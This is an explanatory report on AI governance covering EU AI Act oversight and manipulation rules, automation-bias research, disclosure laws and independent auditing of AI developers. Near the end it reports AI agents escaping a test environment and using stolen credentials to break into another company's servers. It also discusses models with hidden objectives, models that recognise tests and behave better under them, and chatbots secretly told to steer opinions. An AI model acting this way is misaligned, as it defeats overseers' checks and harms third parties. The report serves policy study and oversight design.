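The EU's AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final choice. Many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit assessment and policing. Article 14 requires the developer (the "provider" in the Act) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build them into the software or specify steps for the deployer to take. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that reviewers must be able to do. The examples in the table are invented.

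| What a reviewer must be able to do | Example: an official who handles benefit claims |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | She knows that it often misreads the income of self-employed people |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | She knows that a long run of right answers makes the next error easier to miss |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of fraud |
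| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | She can pay a claim that the system flagged |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt it when it starts to flag every claim from one town |

When a system identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

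Article 14 mostly binds the developer, while the deployer's duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

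*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of labour. It argues that the focus on developers neglects how design and working conditions cause over-reliance, and that a duty to make reviewers aware of the problem is hard to enforce. An official with two minutes per file may understand automation bias and still not have time to resist it. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

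Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

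Many systems will be exempt from the duties even after those dates. Under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already on the market has to comply only if its design changes significantly. A company that sells one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

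The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, because the EU did not postpone that part of the Act. But it postponed the rules that define "high-risk", so a deployer could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply.

### Why reviewers miss errors

In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan published a survey of 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making doubtful software look safe. An agency can adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to defend, and when a decision goes wrong, the agency and the seller can blame the official who approved it. Green would require an agency to prove, before it uses an algorithm, that the use is appropriate and that the planned human review works. The public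 could then accept or reject the plan.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict how defendants would behave. Those who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. For high-risk defendants, the effect of the advice also varied by race.

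Newer experiments are more discouraging about bias, which is one of the main things a reviewer is supposed to catch. In a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

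Professionals may do no better. Also in 2025, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. One would expect this if bias is visible only across many decisions, since each recommendation can look reasonable by itself.

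Reviewers sometimes disagree with an algorithm, but this doesn't always improve decisions. *Man and machine* describes a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't have the tool. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that when American bail judges overrode an algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and 10% did better. According to *Man and machine*, information that an algorithm had not used can help predict the decisions of judges who outperform it. These judges may know something relevant that the software doesn't take into account.

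*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives an example of human review that worked. A default judgment is a ruling that a court can make when the defendant hasn't responded, provided the case meets certain requirements. The AI checked these requirements better than unaided people did, but people working with the AI did better than either on most of them. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught the majority of the AI's mistakes. A likely reason is that each requirement is a narrow question that reviewers can answer by reading the case papers, whereas they can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime.

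These results may not carry over to real offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. A caseworker has more experience than a volunteer in an experiment and more reason to care about the result, but may also have a heavy caseload and tight deadlines.

### How review can gain almost nothing

Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers check every decision and correct 40% of the errors, or 200. They also overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 190 errors.

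errors after review = 500 − 200 + 190 = 490

The agency has paid for 10,000 reviews and removed ten errors. If the developer then improves the system so that it makes only 200 errors, the same reviewers do harm. They correct 80 and add 196 (2% of 9,800), which leaves 316. Review breaks even when:

share of correct decisions overturned = share of errors caught × (errors ÷ correct decisions)

If the software makes 500 errors, reviewers can overturn at most 2.1% of its correct decisions without making the overall results worse. If it makes 200 errors, the limit falls to 0.8%. Reviewers therefore have to become much more selective as the software improves.

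This calculation treats all errors as equal, which may be unfair to the reviewers. If the 200 errors they corrected would have left families without an income, and the 190 they added were small overpayments, the review was well worth doing. An agency therefore needs to count each kind of error separately. Outsiders would learn very little if it published only how often reviewers override the system. In the first example, reviewers overrode 390 decisions, or 3.9%, and nearly half of those changes were mistakes.

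### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials checked the output of a scoring system for years without protecting the families it flagged. Working parents can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. From 2013, the tax authority used software that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. In 2021, Amnesty International reported that the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that officials were not told why an application had scored highly. They therefore could not judge whether the reason for suspicion was a good one, and may have taken the score itself as evidence.

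A family under suspicion could face financial ruin. Under the authority's all-or-nothing rule, a parent who couldn't prove that they had paid their own share of the costs might have to repay the entire benefit for the year, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority also classed many parents as deliberately or grossly at fault, which denied them an ordinary repayment plan.

Parents could object and appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, warned in 2017 that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

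In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

Software was only one of the causes. The all-or-nothing rule did most of the financial damage, and investigators also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they had used the same childcare agency. But the Dutch system already had a version of every safeguard that the two European laws rely on. The officials who looked at flagged applications didn't have enough information to question a score. The lawyer who saw the problem had no authority to fix it, and the court, which did, accepted the tax authority's reading of the law for years.

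### What reviewers need

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a matter of how an organisation works first and screen design second. Reviewers have to know they are allowed to override the system, and doing so must not damage their careers. An official whose manager counts closed cases has a reason to agree with the software, because disagreeing takes a written explanation instead of one click.

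Reviewers also need enough time, and outsiders can check whether they have it with simple arithmetic. Spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 decisions would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. An agency that has budgeted two weeks of one employee's time for those decisions has allowed about 30 seconds for each, so it isn't planning to review them seriously.

A reviewer who sees only the score can do little except trust or distrust it. Reviewers need the original documents and a way to contact the person concerned, as well as the system's confidence, the main factors behind its output, and its known weaknesses. The AI's explanations can't replace independent information. Many dermatologists in Chanda's study gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

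It also helps if reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the system's. In a 2024 experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, people used an AI that was sometimes wrong to help them judge whether defendants were guilty. Its mistakes affected their judgments more when they saw its answer before giving their own. Answering first protects reviewers only partly, because the dermatologists had also done so. It also removes most of the time saved by using AI, so an agency might do it only for a random sample and for the decisions with the most serious consequences.

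An agency can test whether the review works by mixing in cases to which it already knows the right answer, including some that the system got wrong. The test measures the share of errors caught and the share of correct decisions overturned, the two numbers in the calculation above. The agency has to repeat it because reviewers' behaviour changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

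### The right to appeal

Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, brings in the person the decision concerns, who often knows more about the case than any reviewer. It also directs reviewers to the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose 300 people in the benefits example appeal, and the system was wrong about 120 of them. Reviewers with the same accuracy as before would correct 48 of those errors and add about four. That is a net reduction of 44 errors from reviewing 300 cases, compared with ten from reviewing 10,000.

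The weakness of appeals is that most people don't make them. The health research group KFF found that when private Medicare plans in the United States refused advance approval for treatment in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the refusals. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software had a role. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, but with a success rate that high, many of the others would surely have won too.

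A right to appeal is therefore real only if an ordinary person can use it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) argues that people need to be able to learn the reason for a decision, complain, get the decision corrected and, where necessary, receive compensation. The Dutch case suggests two more safeguards. Where possible, the agency should not collect a disputed debt until someone independent has decided the appeal. And when an appeal exposes a fault in the system, the agency should check whether it affected other people, including those who never complained.

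Someone also has to monitor the system as a whole, since an individual appeal will rarely show that the system treats one group worse than another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that this kind of supervision works better for large numbers of decisions but reveals harm to individuals late. An agency that uses only one of these methods will miss errors that the other would have found.

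### When not to automate

Ahn proposes a two-stage rule but does not test it experimentally. The first stage rules out any use of AI that violates people's minimum rights, however accurate it is. The second compares the remaining options on performance and other grounds. The AI Act does something similar. Since February 2025, for example, it has banned systems that rely only on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. No reviewer can make such a system acceptable, because the objection is to punishing or suspecting people for what they are like rather than what they have done.

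Decisions that call for discretion are also poorly suited to automation. German administrative law allows a fully automated decision only where a law permits it and the authority has no discretion. Software can check whether an income is below a limit, but whether a parent should lose a year's benefit over a missing receipt is a question of fairness, and someone should have to give reasons for the answer. The case against automation is also strong when the harm can't be undone, such as the loss of a home or several weeks in jail, because an appeal may come too late.

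Excluding AI from decisions has drawbacks. People also discriminate, get tired and make mistakes, and nine in ten of the bail judges in Angelova's study made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. Requiring a person to make every decision could leave more defendants wrongly in jail.

Benefits agencies can compromise by letting software approve the clear cases but allowing only a person to refuse a claim. If 8,000 of 10,000 claims are clear approvals, reviewers have five times as long for each of the rest. The agency will pay some claims that it shouldn't, but it can check a sample of the approvals later, and no family loses its income because of a score alone. This doesn't work as well for hiring, where choosing one candidate means rejecting another, or for bail, where releasing the wrong person can get someone hurt. Neither field has a safe default, so Green's demand for proof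 matters most there. An employer or court has no good reason to call its reviewers a safeguard unless it can show that they improve on the software.

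## Rules against manipulation and for disclosure

A reviewer can check a benefits decision before it takes effect, but nobody checks a chatbot's answer before the user reads it. Lawmakers have instead tried to protect people's judgment by banning some kinds of influence and requiring companies to disclose others. The EU has gone further than the United States on both.

### The ban in Article 5

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into harmful decisions. A regulator has to establish all of these elements, and a plausible causal link between them:

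1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how regulators should read them, but don't bind the courts.

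A subliminal technique, such as flashing an image too quickly to notice, works outside conscious awareness. A manipulative technique typically exploits a bias or weakness, and a deceptive one relies on false or misleading information. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend to use such a technique. A system might learn to manipulate people because its training rewarded answers they liked, which can also make it sycophantic. A chatbot that gets facts wrong by accident may fall outside the ban if its developer has warned users, taken precautions and kept it out of sensitive uses such as elections.

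The distortion has to be substantial. As in EU consumer law, the regulator only has to prove that the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects, not that a particular person changed their behaviour. If the system tailors its messages to each user, the regulator can look at individual cases instead.

Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a chatbot that promotes self-harm. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission thinks the ban should be read narrowly because the fines are so large. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and partly subjective.

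A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social and economic situation. Under this ban, the regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. Loneliness doesn't count as one of these vulnerabilities because anyone can experience it, so a companion chatbot that exploits lonely adults would be banned only if it met the stricter test of the first ban.

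Parliament and the member states have since added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). These bans should be easier to apply because a regulator can identify the output without showing that it changed anyone's decision.

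### Hidden and open arguments for a policy

Suppose a company secretly tells its chatbot to promote a universal basic income while it helps people with other things, as Velez and colleagues did in their experiment. Suppose also that a user asks another chatbot to make the case for the same policy.

| Element | Hidden argument | Argument the user requested |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably manipulative, since the user doesn't know about the instruction | Open persuasion, unless the chatbot makes false claims |
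| Distortion of behaviour | The company's aim, though the measured effect on opinion is tiny | A larger effect on opinion, but the user invited it |
| Impaired decision | Doubtful, since a passing remark is unlikely to change a vote | Unlikely if the information is accurate |
| Significant harm | None of the recognised kinds | None of the recognised kinds |

On this reading, neither chatbot breaks Article 5. The hidden argument is not covered mainly because it doesn't meet the harm requirement. A voter who comes to favour basic income this way loses some control over their opinion, but suffers no injury, illness or financial loss. The European Commission mentions broader harm to society mainly as something that can compound these harms. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly notes that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing "significant harm".

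The result could be different if the company secretly told its chatbot to discourage vaccination by inventing side effects. The technique would be similar, but children might fall ill because their parents believed the false claims.

An argument that a user requests counts as lawful persuasion if it is transparent and accurate and leaves the user free to evaluate it. Accuracy is the condition most at risk, because some methods that make chatbots more persuasive also make them less accurate.

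The law is stricter about hidden remarks than about open conversations, even though open conversations persuade people far more. This is defensible because someone who asks for the case for basic income knows they are getting one side, while someone who asks for help with a budget has no reason to expect an argument.

Other EU laws may cover the hidden argument better. Consumer law does not require significant harm, but it protects people when they buy things, not when they vote. The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising covers messages designed to influence elections or legislation, including some that an organisation produces in-house. Secretly promoting a particular bill might therefore count as unlabelled political advertising.

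### Disclosing AI

Article 50 of the AI Act has required several kinds of disclosure since 2 August 2026.

| Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a chatbot, voice assistant or agent | Tell people they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Developer of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing, source code, very short outputs |
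| Organisation that publishes a deepfake | Tell the audience that AI made or altered it | A lighter duty for artistic works |
| Organisation that publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Label the text | Text that someone has properly reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) close some loopholes. According to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a company can't bury a transparency notice in its terms and conditions. An AI agent also has to reveal whom it is acting for, so a campaign couldn't lawfully use an agent that poses as an independent adviser. A publisher must label a deepfake even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone.

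But the labelling duty for text doesn't cover a reply that only the person asking can see. So users of a slanted chatbot will learn that they are talking to AI, but not that someone has set it up to favour a party.

Developers can show they comply with the marking duty by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which is voluntary. No single marking technique is reliable enough, so the code generally requires two, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only one. Text shorter than about 150 words needs no watermark, which exempts most social media posts. Around 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. A propagandist who runs an open-weight model can still switch the marking off.

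### Political advertisements and feeds

Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisements to carry a label and an explanation of how the advertiser targeted its audience, including any use of AI. Online advertisers can target people only with personal data collected from them and with their explicit consent. They can't build profiles from sensitive data such as religion. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. That removes hidden targeting from their services but also makes it harder for a new party to reach voters.

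The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors that determine what users see in ranked feeds. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and assess the risks their ranking poses to elections and public debate. The Commission has begun to enforce the Act, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for defects in its public archive of advertisements and for obstructing researchers' access to data. But Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggested that the choice of another feed may come too late for existing users.

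### What labels do

A label helps only if people judge a message better once they know where it came from. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some readers that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels didn't significantly affect how much the arguments changed people's views.

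Labels on news can reduce belief in true stories as well as false ones. In experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that readers rated headlines marked as AI-generated as less accurate, whether or not they were true. The effect of marking a headline as false was about three times as large. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues also found in 2020 that when only some false headlines carry warnings, people find the unmarked false ones more believable.

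Deepfake videos seem especially hard to counteract. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many relied on the video to judge the person's guilt even after a specific warning that it was fake, including some who believed the warning.

A label can also influence the person who has to attach it. In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues tested the wording that Michigan and Florida require on AI-made political ads and found that viewers thought worse of candidates whose ads carried it. This gives candidates a reason to avoid fabricated footage, or to leave off the label where nobody enforces the law.

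### Election deepfakes in US courts

More than half of US states have passed laws on election deepfakes. Most of these laws require a label, ban deceptive deepfakes for a period before the vote, or do both. Courts have rejected some of the broadest laws.

California passed two laws against deceptive election content in 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. One restricted such content and let people sue over it. In August 2025, a federal judge ruled that this law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The other required large platforms to block or label the content. The same judge found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. In January 2026, another federal judge struck down a similar Hawaii law after a challenge by the Babylon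 Bee, a satirical website.

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes shortly before an election. The law has survived so far, mainly on procedural grounds, and X is challenging it. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state's attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that X hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution. If the judge agrees, the law will stay in force, but its constitutionality will remain uncertain.

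Two other Minnesota cases suggest that it may be vulnerable. Cox (2026) reports in *Appeals Court gives Minnesota group leeway to discourage voting by nonincarcerated felons* that an appeals court ruled in August that free speech outweighed the state's efforts against election disinformation. MPR News (2026) reports in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* that in October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the state's ban on AI-made fake nudes, which applies whatever the company knew or intended. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the case may settle what state of mind makes AI companies liable. That matters for chatbots too, because no developer reads every answer its model gives.

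Narrow labelling duties seem more likely to last. California also requires political committees to label AI-altered advertisements, and Kohls's lawsuits did not challenge that law.

### Developers' own rules

Developers have also written rules for how their models should influence people. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026.

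| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden steering | The model must have no agenda of its own; steering includes selective emphasis and omission | The model must not bypass people's reason; influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing is a warning sign |
| Political questions | Objective by default, with a fair account of significant views | Balanced by default, in neutral terms and without unrequested opinions |
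| One-sided arguments on request | Allowed for a general audience | Allowed; the model should be willing to make the best case for most views |
| Tailored political messages | Not allowed if they aim to manipulate particular people or groups | Covered by the general rules on manipulation and harm |

OpenAI's most specific rule on political persuasion concerns whom a message targets, while Anthropic's rules focus on how a message persuades. Tailoring seems to add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, so a rule against targeting alone would miss the larger problem of inaccurate claims. OpenAI does, however, have separate rules on honesty.

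Each company can rewrite its own document. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, but Anthropic also controls the training that is supposed to make Claude refuse.

The companies mostly check compliance themselves. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that two of its models scored 94% and 95% on its own test of even-handedness, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Other leading models scored below 50% on an outside test by Phan and colleagues, which looks for uneven framing. These results don't conflict, because the tests measure different things, but a company that chooses its own test can choose one that makes its models look good. Anthropic did publish its test so that others could run it.

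The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to an official check. Both companies have signed it, and it requires them to assess their most capable models for "harmful manipulation". The term covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, but probably not a mild slant in everyday answers.

### How an organisation could test its chatbot

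*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) includes 14 measures on manipulation and human agency in a training framework for engineers, ethics reviewers and policymakers. For example, a city council that is promoting a new tram line might want to apply them to a chatbot for residents.

The council would first write down what counts as legitimate influence. The chatbot may describe the tram's route and cost, and it may give the council's case if a resident asks, provided it says the case is the council's. It must not bring up the tram when someone asks about an unrelated service such as bin collection.

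The council would then log the chatbot's answers with the instructions and model version that produced them. Without the instructions, an investigator who found ten glowing answers about the tram couldn't tell whether the council had instructed the chatbot to praise it. Staff could also send matching questions from imaginary supporters and opponents, and have colleagues who don't know which side asked compare the answers with the written criteria.

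To check whether the chatbot exploits vulnerability, staff could send the same question twice, mentioning a recent bereavement or money trouble in only one version, and see whether the chatbot pushes harder. The framework also suggests identifying vulnerable users from their behaviour over several sessions in order to protect them. That is risky because a manipulator could use a list of residents who seem lonely or in debt to choose targets. The council could avoid making such a list by giving everyone the same protection. Prégent and Grinbaum acknowledge that logs create a similar conflict with privacy.

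Finally, the council would collect complaints from people who felt manipulated. These complaints would cover only the influence people notice, so a lack of them would be weak evidence that no manipulation had occurred.

Prégent and Grinbaum tried the framework in 11 sessions with 432 people, 250 of them engineering students in one session. They did not measure what the participants learned, so nobody yet knows whether the framework leads to better systems. The council would also be judging its own campaign, a problem it could reduce by letting an opponent of the tram help write the criteria.

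### The free-speech objection

A government that can punish "manipulation" can use that power against its critics. Most political speech tries to change minds, often by appealing to fear or pride, and parody depends on pretence. Under the First Amendment, US courts usually strike down a law that restricts speech because of its content unless the government shows that it has a compelling reason and that narrower measures wouldn't work. In 2012, the Supreme Court held that even deliberate lies have some protection. In 2024, it treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as a form of expression, so First Amendment objections can also apply to rules on ranking. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

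Mandatory labels can restrict speech too. The judge in Kohls's case noted that the label California required would have filled the whole screen of his video.

Disclosure is still the easiest kind of rule to defend, because a short label gives listeners more information without changing the message. In *Citizens United* (2010), the decision that freed companies to spend on elections, the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold disclosure rules for political advertisements.

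There is also a free-speech argument for acting against hidden influence. Free speech is valuable partly because listeners can weigh what they hear and opponents can answer it, and hidden influence makes both harder.

This argument doesn't justify letting officials decide whether a chatbot's answer on immigration is balanced. They would need an official definition of balance, which each new government could change. It is safer to require companies to disclose a chatbot's political slant than to regulate the slant itself. A company could then offer an openly conservative or socialist chatbot.

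### Proving hidden influence

Even a well-drafted ban is useless if nobody can prove a violation, and a small effect on many people is very hard to prove. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups' average opinions, a simple experiment needs roughly:

people per group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.36, like that of one open conversation about basic income, requires about 120 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.034, like that of the hidden remarks, requires about 14,000 per group. Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking people their opinions beforehand, but a regulator would still need the company's help to randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot. An individual voter has no realistic way to show that the chatbot changed their vote.

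Regulators could avoid this problem by looking for the instruction instead of the effect. If investigators found an instruction in a system prompt to favour a policy, or a training reward for leaning left, they wouldn't need an experiment to show its effect. Under Article 5, an aim to distort behaviour satisfies the second element, but the regulator must still show that significant harm is likely. A duty to disclose any instruction to favour a party, candidate or policy would remove that requirement.

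Such a duty would not cover a slant that nobody intended. Outsiders can look for that kind of slant with matched questions like those of Phan and colleagues, or with a comparison like DeliberationBench. The duty would also work only if someone outside the company could inspect its prompts and training records, because a company that hides an instruction from its users is unlikely to report it voluntarily.

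## Independent oversight of AI developers

A hidden instruction or a loyalty trained into an AI system leaves evidence inside the company responsible, perhaps in a system prompt, a training reward or a message between employees. Oversight therefore needs outside bodies that can inspect the companies and act on what they find.

### The powers an overseer needs

An overseer's most basic power is access to models and records. In Samuel Marks and colleagues' auditing exercise, the one team that failed to find a model's hidden objective could only query the model. Useful access also covers training data, system prompts, logs and conversations with staff. Without it, an overseer can check only what the company chooses to describe. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, adds that oversight begins too late unless developers keep records as events happen. An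 account written after an accident by people who may be blamed for it is much less useful.

Testing before release lets an overseer find a problem while the developer can still fix it. It is most important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But testing can miss rare failures. If testers run n conversations and see no failure, they can be 95% confident only that:

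true failure rate < 3 ÷ n (approximately)

Even after 30,000 conversations without a failure, the model might still fail once in every 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

The formula also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in about 11 million of its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring emissions on the road. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could often distinguish tests from real use, so a model might pass a test by behaving better than it would in use, even if nobody had designed it to.

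Incident reporting catches some of what testing misses, and it lets one company learn from another's mistakes. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed high ground. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it. Weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and crashed, killing all 92 people on board. The US government then set up a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA runs it, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

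AI developers have a similar reason to keep quiet about near misses. When an AI system damages another company, the victim may notice, but a failure that stays inside the developer's own network could remain secret. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

An overseer also needs people inside the company who can tell it where to look. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the financial regulator 7%. Most of the employees who were publicly named said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed. The people who know most therefore have good reason to stay silent unless the law protects them.

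Finally, an overseer needs authority to delay or stop a model, or it can only describe a danger and hope that the company listens. An order to shut a model down is useless if the developer has no quick way to do it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in July 2026 would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use it in certain emergencies.

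### What makes an overseer independent

An overseer is independent of a company if the company doesn't control the overseer's income, choose or dismiss it, decide what it sees, or approve what it publishes. Few outside evaluators of AI meet all four conditions.

The best evidence on how to fund and appoint auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. In a randomised experiment published in 2013, the researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass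 a plant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show which one had the largest effect. Measuring soot is also much simpler than judging an AI model. But auditors who misreport a number that anyone could check would probably find it even easier to be lenient when the measure is vague.

A voluntary system in which companies choose their certifier can be worse than having no system. In 2011, Benjamin Edelman reported that websites with a privacy seal sold by TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe had little reason to turn them away.

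A developer's control over what evaluators publish is less visible. In 2025, the nonprofit METR, which tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, evaluated GPT-5. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR may not have changed any conclusions as a result, but readers could not check. A better contract would let the company remove only specified kinds of secret, such as security flaws, and let the evaluator say publicly that material had been removed.

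Some audit firms want stricter rules for themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. An auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market protects firms that do the work properly from cheaper rivals that don't. Both work for firms that could profit from a bigger audit market, but the second is right about the incentives, because a company can pick the least demanding audit if any audit satisfies the requirement.

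Financial auditing already has an answer to Desai's question. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a harsh audit could have cost Andersen much more than the audit fee. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. Inspection hasn't made auditing reliable. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but without inspections these failures would probably have gone unnoticed.

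### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to judge an overseer's position from outside. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

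On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI gave no details, but said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

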